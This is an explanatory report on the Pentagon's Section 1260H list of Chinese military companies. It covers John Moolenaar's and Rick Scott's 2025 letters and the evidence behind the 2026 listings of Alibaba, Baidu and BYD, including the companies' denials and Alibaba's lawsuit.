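# John Moolenaar's 2025 letters and the Pentagon's listing of Alibaba, Baidu and BYD as Chinese military companies

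## What the Section 1260H list is and what it does to a company

The Section 1260H list is a public list of "Chinese military companies" that operate, directly or indirectly, in the United States. Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, to publish it every year until the end of 2030. (Since September 2025 the Pentagon has also used the name Department of War.) John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman from Michigan, chairs the House Select Committee on China, and in 2025 he pressed the Pentagon to add more Chinese technology firms. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, which runs shopping sites and a cloud-computing business; Baidu, a search-engine company; and BYD, an electric-car maker. Moolenaar's committee can investigate companies and write letters about them, but it cannot list them, because Congress gave that decision to the Secretary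 of Defense. According to the Department of War's *NDAA Section 805 Inquiries*, a guidance page for contractors, the Pentagon's Office of Industrial Base Policy researches the candidates. The Deputy Secretary made the final determinations for the 2026 list.

### The legal definition

"Chinese military company" is a legal label that covers far more than arms makers. The Pentagon cites the statute part by part in its official announcement of the current list, the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026).

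To be listed, every company must provide commercial services, manufacture, produce or export, and it must operate directly or indirectly in the United States. Almost any large business meets the first requirement, but the second excludes some firms. The Pentagon removed ten entities in 2026 because it determined that they did not operate in the country, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a law firm's note to clients.

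The company must also have a link to the Chinese state, either through ownership, control or affiliation or through a contribution to "military-civil fusion".

Ownership or control counts, whether direct or indirect, if the owner is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, or one of several other state bodies. Affiliation with such a body is enough too, and so is acting on its behalf, even unofficially. Some lawyers' summaries, among them Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026), describe this part as a link to the PLA or to another organisation under the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands it. The Pentagon applies the amended text much more widely. It also relies on links to the Ministry of State Security and to three agencies of the civilian government:

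- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecoms and the internet;
- the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND);
- the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which holds the state's shares in companies such as China Mobile.

CRRC, which builds trains, is on the list for one stated reason, that SASAC indirectly owns it.

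Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian technology, research and industry serve its armed forces. Congress set out a number of ways in which a company can become a "contributor" to it. The Pentagon's notice and Hogan Lovells' *US Department of Defense issues updated Section 1260H Chinese military companies list* between them show these:

- knowingly receiving government help through science, technology or industrial programmes that serve Chinese military planning. The Pentagon counts the title "Little Giant", which Beijing awards to promising specialised firms, as help of this kind, and it listed the drone maker Autel Robotics on that ground alone;
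- affiliation with MIIT, SASAC, SASTIND, the Ministry of State Security or the PLA;
- being located in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, being affiliated with one, or receiving government support through one;
- holding a government licence for military production;
- taking part in platforms for buying military equipment;
- anything else that the Secretary of Defense considers appropriate.

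The last item leaves the Secretary a great deal of room, though the Pentagon did not need it for Alibaba, Baidu or BYD.

In the defence act for 2025, Congress added a rule for corporate groups based on ownership of 50 per cent or more. Hogan Lovells reads it as extending a company's status to both its parent and its majority-owned subsidiaries. Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) mentions only that the owner of a Chinese military company becomes one itself. The difference matters less than it seems for subsidiaries, because the main contracting ban covers any company that a listed firm controls, whether or not the Pentagon has named it. According to Kharon, a research company that tracks sanctions and trade restrictions, the defence act for 2026 extended the list to affiliates of listed firms, even if they operate outside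 China.

### How an internet company can qualify

A company that runs a shopping site, rents out cloud computing, has an office in California and has never sold anything to an army still meets the two general requirements, because it provides commercial services and operates in the United States. If it works on a project with MIIT and the Pentagon regards that as an affiliation, the company is linked to one of the named state bodies and also counts as a military-civil fusion contributor, a category that includes companies affiliated with MIIT. The Pentagon can then list the company without showing that any soldier ever used its products.

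MIIT regulates websites, but it also oversees universities with deep ties to the PLA. Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues (2025) made this point about the Harbin Institute of Technology in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. But a large Chinese internet company can hardly avoid dealing with the ministry that regulates its industry, so it matters a great deal how much contact counts as "affiliation".

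The Pentagon's published grounds for listing Alibaba and Baidu follow this pattern and are the same for both companies: indirect affiliation with SASAC, and a contribution to military-civil fusion through affiliation with MIIT. *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) describes the MIIT link as projects with the ministry. The Pentagon's entries for the two firms do not name the projects or mention the PLA.

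### What follows from a listing

For its first few years the list was mainly what WilmerHale calls a "name and shame" tool. It carried no penalty of its own, and any damage, which could be large, came from how investors, lenders and customers reacted. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, and the battery maker CATL, in an update that brought the list to 134 entities. Tencent's shares fell by 10 per cent shortly afterwards, according to Kharon's *Tencent, CATL Among 70 Firms Hit by DOD Chinese Military Company Designation*. Cross (2026), in *U.S. Department Of War Expands Section 1260H List*, describes a less visible risk. Companies often promise in loan agreements that they are not the target of sanctions "or similar restrictive measures", and a lender might treat a listing as a breach and demand early repayment.

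Congress has since attached a series of restrictions to the list. One that directly affects AI companies took effect on 17 January 2026. Kobes and colleagues explain that contractors may not use AI products from listed firms on Pentagon contracts unless they show that no reasonable alternative exists and the Secretary grants a waiver. The restriction applied to Alibaba's and Baidu's models once the Pentagon listed the two companies.

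**The ban on direct contracts** began on 30 June 2026. Under Section 805 of the defence act for 2024, the Pentagon may not enter into, renew or extend a contract for goods, services or technology with a listed company or any company it controls. Alibaba was never likely to be a major supplier to the US armed forces, and Cleary Gottlieb expects the ban's immediate effect to be limited, given the kind of companies on the list.

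**The ban on indirect purchases** follows on 30 June 2027 and will affect more contractors. From then on, the Pentagon may not sign contracts with anyone for goods or services that include goods or services from a listed firm. The law, which Wifcon's *Sec. 805. Prohibition of the Department of Defense Procurement* reproduces in full, exempts components, although several summaries make it sound like a ban on every Chinese part in the supply chain. A contractor that resells a listed firm's finished product to the Pentagon would fall under the ban, while one that builds a listed firm's battery cells into its own equipment would have a good argument that it does not. Kobes and colleagues think it is still unclear how far down the supply chain the Pentagon's regulations will reach. WilmerHale reads the exemption as covering both components and the parts inside them.

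Both bans also exempt authorised intelligence activities and services that connect to a third party's facilities, such as roaming between telephone networks. Congress protected contracts that predate the relevant ban, even if the Pentagon later modifies, extends or renews them. The prohibition on renewing or extending contracts therefore applies only to those signed after the ban begins.

A contractor that cannot comply in time can ask for a waiver, but it must give a compelling reason for needing longer and submit a plan for phasing out the listed firm's products. A waiver can last until the Secretary determines that viable suppliers exist outside China. Michael Cadenazzi, the official in charge of industrial base policy, urged companies not to wait, warning in Federal News Network's *DoD issues guidance as ban on Chinese companies takes effect* (2026) that anyone who starts asking in 2027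 faces "a painful process for everyone".

**The lobbying rule** affects listed companies' access to Washington. Section 851 of the defence act for 2025 bars the Pentagon from contracting with a company if that company, its parent or its subsidiary has a contract with a lobbyist who also acts for a listed firm. Congress drafted the section badly. Covington's *New Law Appears to Restrict Defense Contractors from Retaining Consultants Who Lobby* (2025) notes that the central sentence seems to lack a word or phrase, and the firm's lawyers had to work out its meaning from the section's title. Under the Pentagon's reading, set out in the Department of War's *Section 851 Implementation*, the rule covers lobbying firms that represent both a defence contractor (or its parent or subsidiary) and a listed company, with a safe harbour linked to contractors' making reasonable inquiries about whom their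 lobbyists represent.

Kobes and colleagues date the ban from 23 December 2024, when the act became law, while Morrison Foerster gives 30 June 2026. The later date is correct for the ban itself, and the contract rule that implements it took effect only the day before. Alibaba may still hire lobbyists, but a lobbying firm with defence clients now has a strong reason to turn it away. "Lobbying activities" here include research and planning in support of a meeting with officials, so the rule also covers a firm that does this work without attending the meeting.

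### What a listing does not do

Americans may still buy from a listed company, sell to it and invest in it. Cross contrasts the list with the Treasury's main sanctions list, which cuts the people and companies on it off from most dealings with Americans. Section 805 binds the Pentagon alone, as Cleary Gottlieb notes, and other federal agencies can go on buying from listed firms unless a different law stops them. One such law, the BIOSECURE Act, will eventually restrict federal spending on biotechnology from listed firms. (It is also a "Section 851", but of the defence act for 2026.)

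A listing also does not remove a company's shares from an American stock exchange. The Treasury keeps a separate list of Chinese military-industrial companies whose publicly traded securities Americans may not buy or sell. The Pentagon's decision does not add a company to the Treasury's list, but the defence act for 2026 requires the president to report to Congress on whether any firm on the Section 1260H list qualifies. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD all have securities available to US investors, so being added to the Treasury's list would probably hurt them far more than losing access to Pentagon contracts they were not seeking.

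Export controls are also separate from the list, but Kobes and colleagues call a listing a "red flag", meaning that an American exporter should check whether the customer is a military end user before shipping controlled goods or technology. According to DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026), a listed company can send the Pentagon evidence and ask it to reconsider. It can also sue.

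### The Xiaomi ruling

The smartphone maker Xiaomi sued early and won. On 14 January 2021 the Pentagon named it a "Communist Chinese military company" under Section 1237 of the defence act for 1999. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Congress passed that older law so that Americans would know whether their taxes were funding the PLA. The law was stronger than Section 1260H because it let the president use emergency economic powers against listed companies. The federal district court in Washington blocked Xiaomi's listing and, later in 2021, vacated it. The court found that the Pentagon's record did not adequately show that the PLA owned, controlled or was affiliated with Xiaomi.

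The Xiaomi case showed that a judge would examine the evidence for a listing and could find it too weak, even when the government invoked national security. Congress had already created the military-civil fusion route in Section 1260H, which became law on 1 January 2021, two weeks before the Pentagon listed Xiaomi. The case made that route more useful, because a listing based on a company's affiliation with MIIT does not need the proof of a PLA connection that was missing in Xiaomi's case. The amendments in the defence act for 2025 made such listings easier to support.

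The same amendments require the Pentagon to publish a justification for its decisions, according to a summary of the act by With Honor, an organisation that supports military veterans in Congress. The 2026 list is the first to give reasons for each company. The reasons are often only a sentence or two long, but a company can see from them which part of the definition it has to contest. WilmerHale reports that up to June 2026 the Pentagon had successfully defended its use of Section 1260H in court, under a standard of review that generally favours federal agencies.

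In December 2025, Moolenaar and eight other Republican lawmakers asked Hegseth to list Xiaomi again. They acknowledged the 2021 defeat and relied mainly on later evidence.

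## What Moolenaar asked for in 2025

Moolenaar wrote about dozens of Chinese companies in 2025 and asked for different actions against them. He asked the stock-market regulator to remove Alibaba and Baidu from American exchanges. He asked the Pentagon to put Unitree, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and more than a dozen other firms on the Section 1260H list. But in his known letters to Hegseth that year, he did not ask by name for Alibaba, Baidu or BYD to be added. Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida who co-signed most of Moolenaar's letters, made that request in a letter of his own.

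| Date | Recipient | Signatories | Companies | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Moolenaar, Scott and eight other members of Congress | 20, including Alibaba and Baidu | Start removing them from US exchanges |
| 6 May | The Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission | All 24 members of the Select Committee | Unitree | Investigate it and consider blacklisting it |
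| 16 July | SEC and the US audit regulator | Moolenaar and Scott | Chinese firms on US exchanges in general | Give an urgent briefing on investor risks |
| 2 December | SEC | Moolenaar and Scott | None by name | Explain what further legal powers it needs |
| 18 December | The Pentagon | Moolenaar, Scott and seven other Republicans | 17 entries, including DeepSeek, Unitree and Xiaomi | Add them to the Section 1260H list |
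| 18 December | The Pentagon | Scott alone | Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and five firms he did not name | Add them to the Section 1260H list |

### The campaign to delist Alibaba and Baidu

In their letter of 2 May, Moolenaar and Scott (2025) urged Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, to begin delisting companies "inseparable from China's military-industrial system" or unable to comply with US disclosure law. Reuters' *Republican lawmakers push SEC to delist Chinese firms with alleged military ties* (2025) put the number at 25, but the letter profiles 20. The signatories called these "merely examples" and noted that 286 Chinese firms had shares on major US exchanges. BYD was not among the 20. Its main listings are in Hong Kong and Shenzhen, and the letter dealt only with companies on American exchanges.

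The signatories checked each company for six features, such as links to forced labour, a Communist Party branch and a role in military-civil fusion. Alibaba and Baidu each had five, all except existing US sanctions. The signatories counted a company as having a role in military-civil fusion if it supplied the Chinese military or its end users, or bought from them. Section 1260H uses a different definition, so marking Alibaba as having such a role did not amount to claiming that the Pentagon could list it.

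Much of Moolenaar and Scott's argument would apply to almost any Chinese company. They pointed to laws that oblige firms to help the intelligence services and secrecy rules that stop firms from telling investors about it. They also objected to "variable interest entities", shell-company arrangements through which foreigners invest in a Chinese business without owning any of it. These are reasons for an investor to be wary of all 286 firms, but they do little to show that Alibaba in particular helps the PLA.

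In July, Moolenaar and Scott approached the SEC again, asking it and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, for a briefing. They feared that a 2022 agreement on inspecting Chinese companies' auditors let Beijing withhold information, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Scott Demand Answers from SEC and PCAOB on Chinese Companies' Access* (2025). By law, a foreign company should lose its US listing if the board cannot fully inspect its audits for two years in a row.

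On 17 November Moolenaar responded to a Financial Times report about Alibaba and the PLA. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar: Alibaba Shouldn't Have Access to U.S. Markets and Innovation* (2025), he argued that Chinese law left Alibaba "no choice" but to hand over customer data and details of software weaknesses. He wanted the government and industry to end Chinese companies' access to American markets. The statement mentioned his delisting request from May but not the Section 1260H list.

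Moolenaar and Scott (2025) wrote to Atkins again on 2 December. This time they named no Chinese company and asked three questions, all about whether the SEC needed stronger powers to suspend or delist foreign firms. The House Select Committee on China published the letter six days later, and its *Moolenaar, Scott to SEC Chair* (2025) presents the letter as a continuation of those from May and July.

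### The Unitree letter

Moolenaar's first request of 2025 involving the Section 1260H list concerned Unitree, a company in Hangzhou that makes robot dogs and humanoid robots. On 6 May every member of the Select Committee, Democrats included, wrote about it to Hegseth, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. The House Select Committee on China (2025) asked the three to investigate Unitree and then "consider" three measures:

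- listing it under Section 1260H;
- adding it to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it;
- adding it to the communications commission's Covered List, which is meant to keep risky equipment out of American networks.

Moolenaar was less patient in public. The following day, he said in the House Select Committee on China's press release *Trojan Horse Tech* (2025), "We must act now to ban and blacklist Unitree".

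Much of the letter was about Unitree's American customers. In March 2025, security researchers had found that the company's robots had an undocumented remote-access service, CloudSail, turned on by default. Anyone with the right key could apparently watch a robot's video or log in to it, and the researchers identified 1,900 connected machines. The committee added that American police forces, prisons and military sites had used Unitree robots, and that one vendor planned to place 100 of them in a state prison system. This could justify keeping the robots out of prisons and off American networks, but it has little bearing on whether Unitree contributes to military-civil fusion in China, which the Pentagon has to decide under Section 1260H.

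### The December letter

On 18 December, Moolenaar and eight other Republicans sent Hegseth a much broader letter. Ten of its twelve pages are devoted to evidence about individual companies. Besides Moolenaar and Scott, the signatories were Rick Crawford and Andrew Garbarino, who chair the House committees on intelligence and homeland security, and five subcommittee chairs: Rob Wittman, Bill Huizenga, Dusty Johnson, Darin LaHood and Andy Ogles.

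Moolenaar and colleagues asked Hegseth to add the companies in 17 entries:

- **biotechnology:** WuXi AppTec, WuXi Biologics and WuXi XDC (a single entry), and GenScript;
- **sensors, surveillance and robotics:** Tiandy, Unitree, Livox, LeiShen, RoboSense, CloudMinds and the Beijing Humanoid Robotics Innovation Center;
- **consumer devices:** Xiaomi;
- **AI models:** DeepSeek;
- **displays:** BOE and Tianma;
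- **chips and electronics:** Hua Hong, Shennan Circuits and Kingsemi;
- **batteries:** Gotion.

Han, in *US lawmakers urge Pentagon to add DeepSeek, Xiaomi to China military-linked firms*, gives the number as 19, the total if each WuXi company is counted separately. Some of the requests repeated ones from 2024. The Select Committee asked for WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics to be listed in February of that year, and Moolenaar asked for BOE and Tianma to be listed later that year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Panel Backs Expanding Pentagon's 1260H List* (2025).

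Alibaba, Baidu and BYD appear only in a short passage near the beginning of the letter. "We applaud recent actions taken by the Department", the lawmakers wrote. They cited the listing of Tencent in January 2025 and the news that Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg had told Congress in a letter of 7 October that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD belonged on the list. These three were not among the companies the lawmakers wanted Hegseth to add.

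The lawmakers were applauding a decision that the Pentagon had not yet carried out. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025), which broke the news, reported that it was unclear whether the companies had been formally added to the list. The lawmakers may have seen no need to ask for a step the Pentagon had already concluded it should take. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List Deepseek, Gotion* (2025) also suggests this. It quotes the signatories as calling the companies they wanted listed "the next logical tranche", although this phrase does not appear in the letter that the Select Committee posted.

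### Scott's separate letter

In a three-page letter to Hegseth, also dated 18 December and signed by him alone, Scott (2025) supported the Pentagon's reported conclusion and did urge it to add Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and five other companies "in the coming weeks". He set out allegations against each of the first three, partly by quoting what he and Moolenaar had told the SEC about Baidu in May. The Office of Senator Rick Scott (2025) announced this letter the next day in *Sen. Rick Scott Urges DoW Sec. Hegseth to Add Alibaba*, without mentioning the one he had signed with Moolenaar.

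The two requests were easy to confuse because both letters went to the same man on the same date, Scott signed both, and both cited the news about Feinberg. Republic World's *US Lawmakers Urge War Department to List Chinese Tech Firms Including DeepSeek* (2025) says in its headline and summary that the nine lawmakers wanted Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and Tencent on the list, though the article itself correctly describes the passage as praise. The mention of Tencent suggests that the headline was based on that passage and not on Scott's letter, because Tencent had been on the list for almost a year and nobody needed to request it. Reuters' report, reprinted as ARY News' *US lawmakers urge Pentagon to add DeepSeek, Xiaomi to list of firms*, correctly leaves Alibaba, Baidu and BYD out of the request.

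An earlier letter from Moolenaar to Hegseth could still make the common account true, but no such letter has come to light. The House Select Committee on China (2025) did write to Hegseth on 16 June, but about checking defence contractors for foreign ownership. The committee's later account also supports the narrower reading. In June 2026, *Moolenaar: American Companies & Governments Should Cut Ties* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) described the December letter as a request to list BOE, RoboSense, Tianma, Unitree, WuXi AppTec "and other companies". That description leaves out Alibaba, which would have been the obvious company to name if Moolenaar had asked for its listing.

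### The evidence on DeepSeek, Unitree, Xiaomi and WuXi AppTec

The December letter cites evidence of sales to the PLA and of looser ties to it, such as a university, business park or investor in common, often in the same entry. Some ties that look remote from any army still matter under the legal definition.

**DeepSeek** faces the most direct accusation of the four. A senior State Department official told Reuters that the AI developer had "willingly provided" support to China's armed forces and spy agencies and would probably continue to. The official said DeepSeek appeared in more than 150 procurement records of the PLA and other parts of the Chinese defence industry, and had provided technology services to PLA research institutes.

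Services to a PLA institute would be direct supply. But the lawmakers did not name the official or reproduce any of the records, so their case depends on one person's description. The number of records is also weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone can download DeepSeek's published models and a contractor can build a military product on one without dealing with the company. Republic World reports that PLA procurement notices from April to October 2025 asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Another supplier could have provided those tools. The official also accused DeepSeek of keeping its access to advanced Nvidia chips despite US restrictions, and of trying to evade export controls through shell companies in Southeast Asia. That would be a matter for the Commerce Department more than for the Section 1260H list. The rest of the entry is about the Chinese police, who use DeepSeek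 to analyse surveillance video and draft incident reports.

**Unitree** is in the letter largely because PLA troops used a robot dog fitted with a rifle in "Golden Dragon 2024", an exercise with Cambodia. Chinese state media showed it operating beside infantry in an urban assault drill. The footage is good evidence that the PLA has Unitree robots and is interested in arming them, but it does not show who sold the robot to the PLA or who fitted the rifle. The US Army is also interested in these robots. In May, the Select Committee cited Army purchasing waivers from 2023 and 2024 for Unitree models.

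The May letter had better evidence of sales. The committee cited procurement notices to show that Unitree had sold robots to Beihang University and the North University of China, both known for weapons research. It also wrote that in 2025 Unitree had signed a partnership with Jianshe, one of the developers of a PLA robot called the "Machine Wolf". The committee's sources for the partnership were Chinese social-media posts and an article speculating about the two firms. The nine lawmakers used none of this in December, but they did repeat that Unitree is based in a Hangzhou technology zone described as a "military-civil fusion" zone. Such an address can be enough for the Pentagon to list a company without proving a sale.

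In December the lawmakers wrote that Unitree had investment from a state fund of roughly 140 billion yuan. In May the committee had put the fund at roughly 140 billion dollars, which would make it about seven times larger. Both figures are for the whole fund, and neither letter gives the amount that Unitree received.

**Xiaomi** was the hardest case because a court had already found the evidence of its PLA ties inadequate. Moolenaar and his colleagues relied mainly on newer evidence. They cited a 2021 medical study that a Xiaomi-affiliated researcher wrote with staff of PLA hospitals, using PLA patient data, and a 500-million-yuan programme for young academics at more than 20 universities. Two of those universities belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group with long-standing ties to China's defence industry. They also noted that Xiaomi leads a project in a government robotics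 programme.

None of this is a sale to the PLA. The medical study does show contact with the PLA, but it was about predicting which patients with severe muscle breakdown will need kidney treatment. The robotics project could matter more in law, but only if the government programme behind it serves Chinese military planning. The lawmakers called the programme "dual-use" and said it supported manufacturing relevant to defence, but they did not show that it served military planning. If the Pentagon relied on the project, Xiaomi's lawyers would surely challenge that point first.

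The footnotes further weaken the Xiaomi entry. The lawmakers cited a paper about Xiaomi's speech-translation system to support the claim that the company leads a national robotics project. They cited a 2020 report for the academic programme, which began in 2022, so the report could support only what they wrote about the universities. The link to that report, like several others in the letter, carries a tracking tag naming ChatGPT, so whoever compiled the notes probably found some of the sources with the chatbot. The claims could still be true, but the Pentagon would have to find its own proof before defending them in court.

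**WuXi AppTec** provides research and manufacturing services to drug companies, and the evidence against it consists of connections to military-linked organizations. The lawmakers wrote that WuXi's management committee had included representatives of the PLA's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and the Fourth Military Medical University. They also wrote that the company had received investment from a military-civil fusion fund linked to the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the state-owned maker of the PLA's fighter aircraft. Company executives also sat on national drug-development committees with PLA medical institutes.

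PLA representatives on a management committee would be a serious matter because they could influence the company from within. But the lawmakers did not name the representatives, give dates, or make clear which of the three WuXi companies they served. They also did not give the size of the fund's stake, which makes its investment harder to interpret. The joint university lecture they cited, given in 2019 by an army general and the head of WuXi Biologics, provides almost no information about WuXi AppTec.

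Reuters' report on the December letter includes no reply from any of the four companies. Xiaomi had already sued over the earlier listing. Han notes that the drone maker DJI and the sensor maker Hesai also sued over their listings, arguing that they had no military links.

Some of the least known companies in the letter had the clearest ties to the PLA. Tianma makes military-grade displays for cockpits, and the State Department has identified it as a subsidiary of AVIC, which was already on the Section 1260H list. AVIC also owns a majority of Shennan Circuits. LeiShen makes lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, and one of them appeared on a PLA armoured vehicle in Beijing's 2025 Victory Day parade.

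## The allegations against Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, and their denials

The Pentagon's published grounds for listing Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are much milder than what American officials and politicians had alleged in 2025. According to a White House memo, Alibaba was helping the Chinese military operate against American targets. Rick Scott told Hegseth there was "ample public evidence" that all three companies were colluding with the Chinese military. When the Pentagon listed them in June 2026, it cited ties to two civilian agencies and, for BYD, a military-civil fusion zone.

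The table shows the links the Pentagon cited in its Federal Register notice. It also includes Sugon, a supercomputer maker on the list, for comparison.

| Company | State-assets commission (SASAC) | Industry ministry (MIIT) | Military-civil fusion zone | PLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Indirect affiliation | Affiliation | Not cited | Not cited |
| Baidu | Indirect affiliation | Affiliation | Not cited | Not cited |
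| BYD | Direct and indirect affiliation | Indirect affiliation | Located in one or affiliated with one | Not cited |
| Sugon | Indirect affiliation | Indirect affiliation | Not cited | Indirect affiliation |

The Pentagon also named the PLA in its entries for the display maker BOE and the shipping group COSCO, so it was willing to make that accusation publicly against large commercial firms. However, the law requires it to publish only the unclassified part of the list, and officials may have left out classified evidence about Alibaba, Baidu or BYD.

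### Alibaba

#### The White House memo

On 14 November 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had obtained a White House national security memo about Alibaba. The memo included declassified top-secret intelligence, according to The Standard's *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports*. Its authors accused the company of giving technical support to Chinese military "operations" against targets in the United States. News reports and Scott's letter describe three kinds of help:

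- **customer data**, including IP addresses, wifi information and payment records, which Alibaba allegedly gave to the Chinese authorities and the PLA;
- **AI services** for the PLA;
- **"zero-day" vulnerabilities**, which are software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed.

Scott wrote that Alibaba itself had provided the software flaws, but Firstpost's *Alibaba enabled Chinese military cyber activity, provided data access, US memo alleges* (2025) reports the accusation that some of its employees did. An engineer might pass on a flaw without management's knowledge, so the memo may support less than Scott claimed.

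AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025) noted that the Financial Times could not independently verify any of this. A CNBC story, *Alibaba is helping Chinese military to target U.S., White House memo claims*, reported that the newspaper did not publish the whole memo and that it was unclear when the White House had released it. The White House did not respond to CNBC's questions, while the Financial Times stood by its reporting. Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) added that the memo gave no details of what the Chinese military was supposedly targeting. The report is therefore good evidence that someone in the US government made these accusations, but it gives outsiders almost no way to judge whether they are true. It is also unclear whose data was involved, since AFP wrote of "customer data", while Trivium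 China (2025), a research firm, described it as the data of American users.

Alibaba told AFP that the article's assertions were "completely false". It called the memo a "malicious PR operation" by "a rogue voice" who wanted to undermine Trump's trade deal with China, which was then about two weeks old. Trivium China raised another possible motive, asking whether Washington was looking for a reason to go after developers of open Chinese AI models. Several large American technology companies use Alibaba's Qwen models, which anyone can download. The accusations could still be true even if either motive were real.

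Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, also denied the claims. He said his government would never require companies to "collect or provide data located in foreign countries in violation of local laws". His assurance did not cover data stored in China or software flaws.

Scott argued that the memo's claims alone "appear to meet the statutory definition" of a Chinese military company. He might be right if the claims are true, because a company can qualify by acting on the PLA's behalf, even unofficially. But he supported his argument by pointing out that Alibaba provides commercial services, which does not establish a link to the PLA.

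#### The Pentagon's grounds

The Pentagon made a different claim, that Alibaba has an affiliation with MIIT. It did not accuse Alibaba of passing on data or software flaws, and it does not need to prove the memo's allegations to defend the listing. The newspaper report is also unlikely to have prompted the Pentagon's conclusion, since Feinberg had told Congress five weeks before the report that Alibaba belonged on the list.

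Liao and Bacic (2026) report in *Why Did the U.S. Label Alibaba as a Chinese Military Company?*, an article for Kharon, that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to explain the grounds further. They suggest that Qianxun Spatial Intelligence, a satellite-positioning company, might offer a clue. Alibaba founded it in 2015 with Norinco, a state-owned arms maker that still holds 32 per cent. Alibaba's venture-capital vehicle gave up its 50 per cent stake in 2018, but two executives tied to Alibaba ultimately own around 45 per cent between them. Qianxun also uses Alibaba's cloud services.

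Qianxun built a network of ground stations that makes BeiDou, China's equivalent of GPS, more precise. The PLA uses BeiDou for navigation and combat training. Qianxun has also worked with Norinco on two drone-related patents.

Norinco belongs to SASAC, so the joint venture would fit the Pentagon's phrase "indirectly affiliated with SASAC" quite well. But it is a guess that the Pentagon was referring to the venture. The Pentagon has not mentioned Qianxun, and Alibaba's stake in it would not explain why Baidu's entry has the same wording. Satellite positioning also has many civilian uses.

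Moolenaar has treated the connection as settled. In a letter published in July 2026, he urged Ted Leonsis, who owns the Washington Capitals and Wizards, to end his business with Alibaba. The House Select Committee on China (2026) quotes him as writing that Alibaba had "obscured its ownership" of a key BeiDou contractor. He added that BeiDou would tell PLA soldiers "where to strike" and that "Alibaba Cloud will help them do so". Liao and Bacic thought the 2018 sale was effectively a reshuffle, but they did not show that the two executives hold their shares for Alibaba or that Alibaba's cloud business works for the PLA.

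#### Alibaba's answer to the listing

When news of the Feinberg letter broke in November 2025, Alibaba said it was "not a Chinese military company, nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", according to Capaccio's *Pentagon cited Alibaba on Chinese military aid in Oct 7 letter*. Alibaba (2026) repeated this in a stock-exchange filing the day after the listing and called its inclusion "a mistake".

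Both times, Alibaba added that it does no business related to US military procurement and could therefore carry on "business as usual". That claim concerns how much the listing will harm Alibaba, not whether the company helps the PLA. But when Alibaba sued the Pentagon two weeks later, it told the court that it was losing backers in the United States and that the damage was significant.

In the lawsuit, Alibaba's lawyers wrote that "a regulator is not an affiliate", according to *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026). They argued that all companies operating in China, including American ones, have to comply with MIIT's rules, and that Alibaba has no relationship with SASAC. They also said that Alibaba has no military licence and that none of its directors "has any military affiliation". *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (Daily Sabah, 2026)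 quotes them as writing that Alibaba's products are for retail, logistics and corporate computing, "not weapons, defense, or intelligence".

The points about licences, directors and weapons do little to undermine the listing, because the Pentagon did not rely on any of them. The point about regulators is much stronger. If the Pentagon has evidence only of permits and inspections, Alibaba has a good case, but evidence of joint technology projects would be harder to answer. The Pentagon gave notice on 30 July 2026 that it had produced its administrative record, the file of material on which it based its decision, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense* (2026).

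### Baidu

No one has published an accusation against Baidu as serious as those in the White House memo. Scott's letter contains five main points about the company, one taken from a 2017 article in the Australian Financial Review and four from the May letter to the SEC.

The newspaper article was about Baidu setting up internal Communist Party committees. These committees may give the party influence over Baidu, but they do not connect the company to the armed forces.

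Scott also said in the letter to the SEC that Baidu Maps is "embedded" in the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system the authorities in Xinjiang use to monitor Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. This is a serious human-rights concern, but it links Baidu to policing in Xinjiang, and Scott did not claim that the PLA was using the maps. He also did not make clear whether Baidu had adapted its maps for the platform or the developers had plugged in an ordinary mapping service.

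Baidu had also bought high-performance computers from Sugon, which the United States has sanctioned for aiding China's nuclear weapons programme. The purchase gave money to a company with military ties, but there is no sign that any of Baidu's technology went to the PLA as a result.

The last two points are closer to military-civil fusion. Scott wrote that China had selected Baidu eight years earlier to lead a national AI laboratory, and that the company had a quantum research centre with "military-linked institutions". The PLA could obtain Baidu's technology through joint research. But Scott did not name the institutions or say what they were working on, and a national laboratory may do purely civilian research.

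The Pentagon cited none of this. It might have had government work such as the AI laboratory in mind when it alleged an affiliation with MIIT, but neither Scott nor the Pentagon has connected the laboratory to that ministry.

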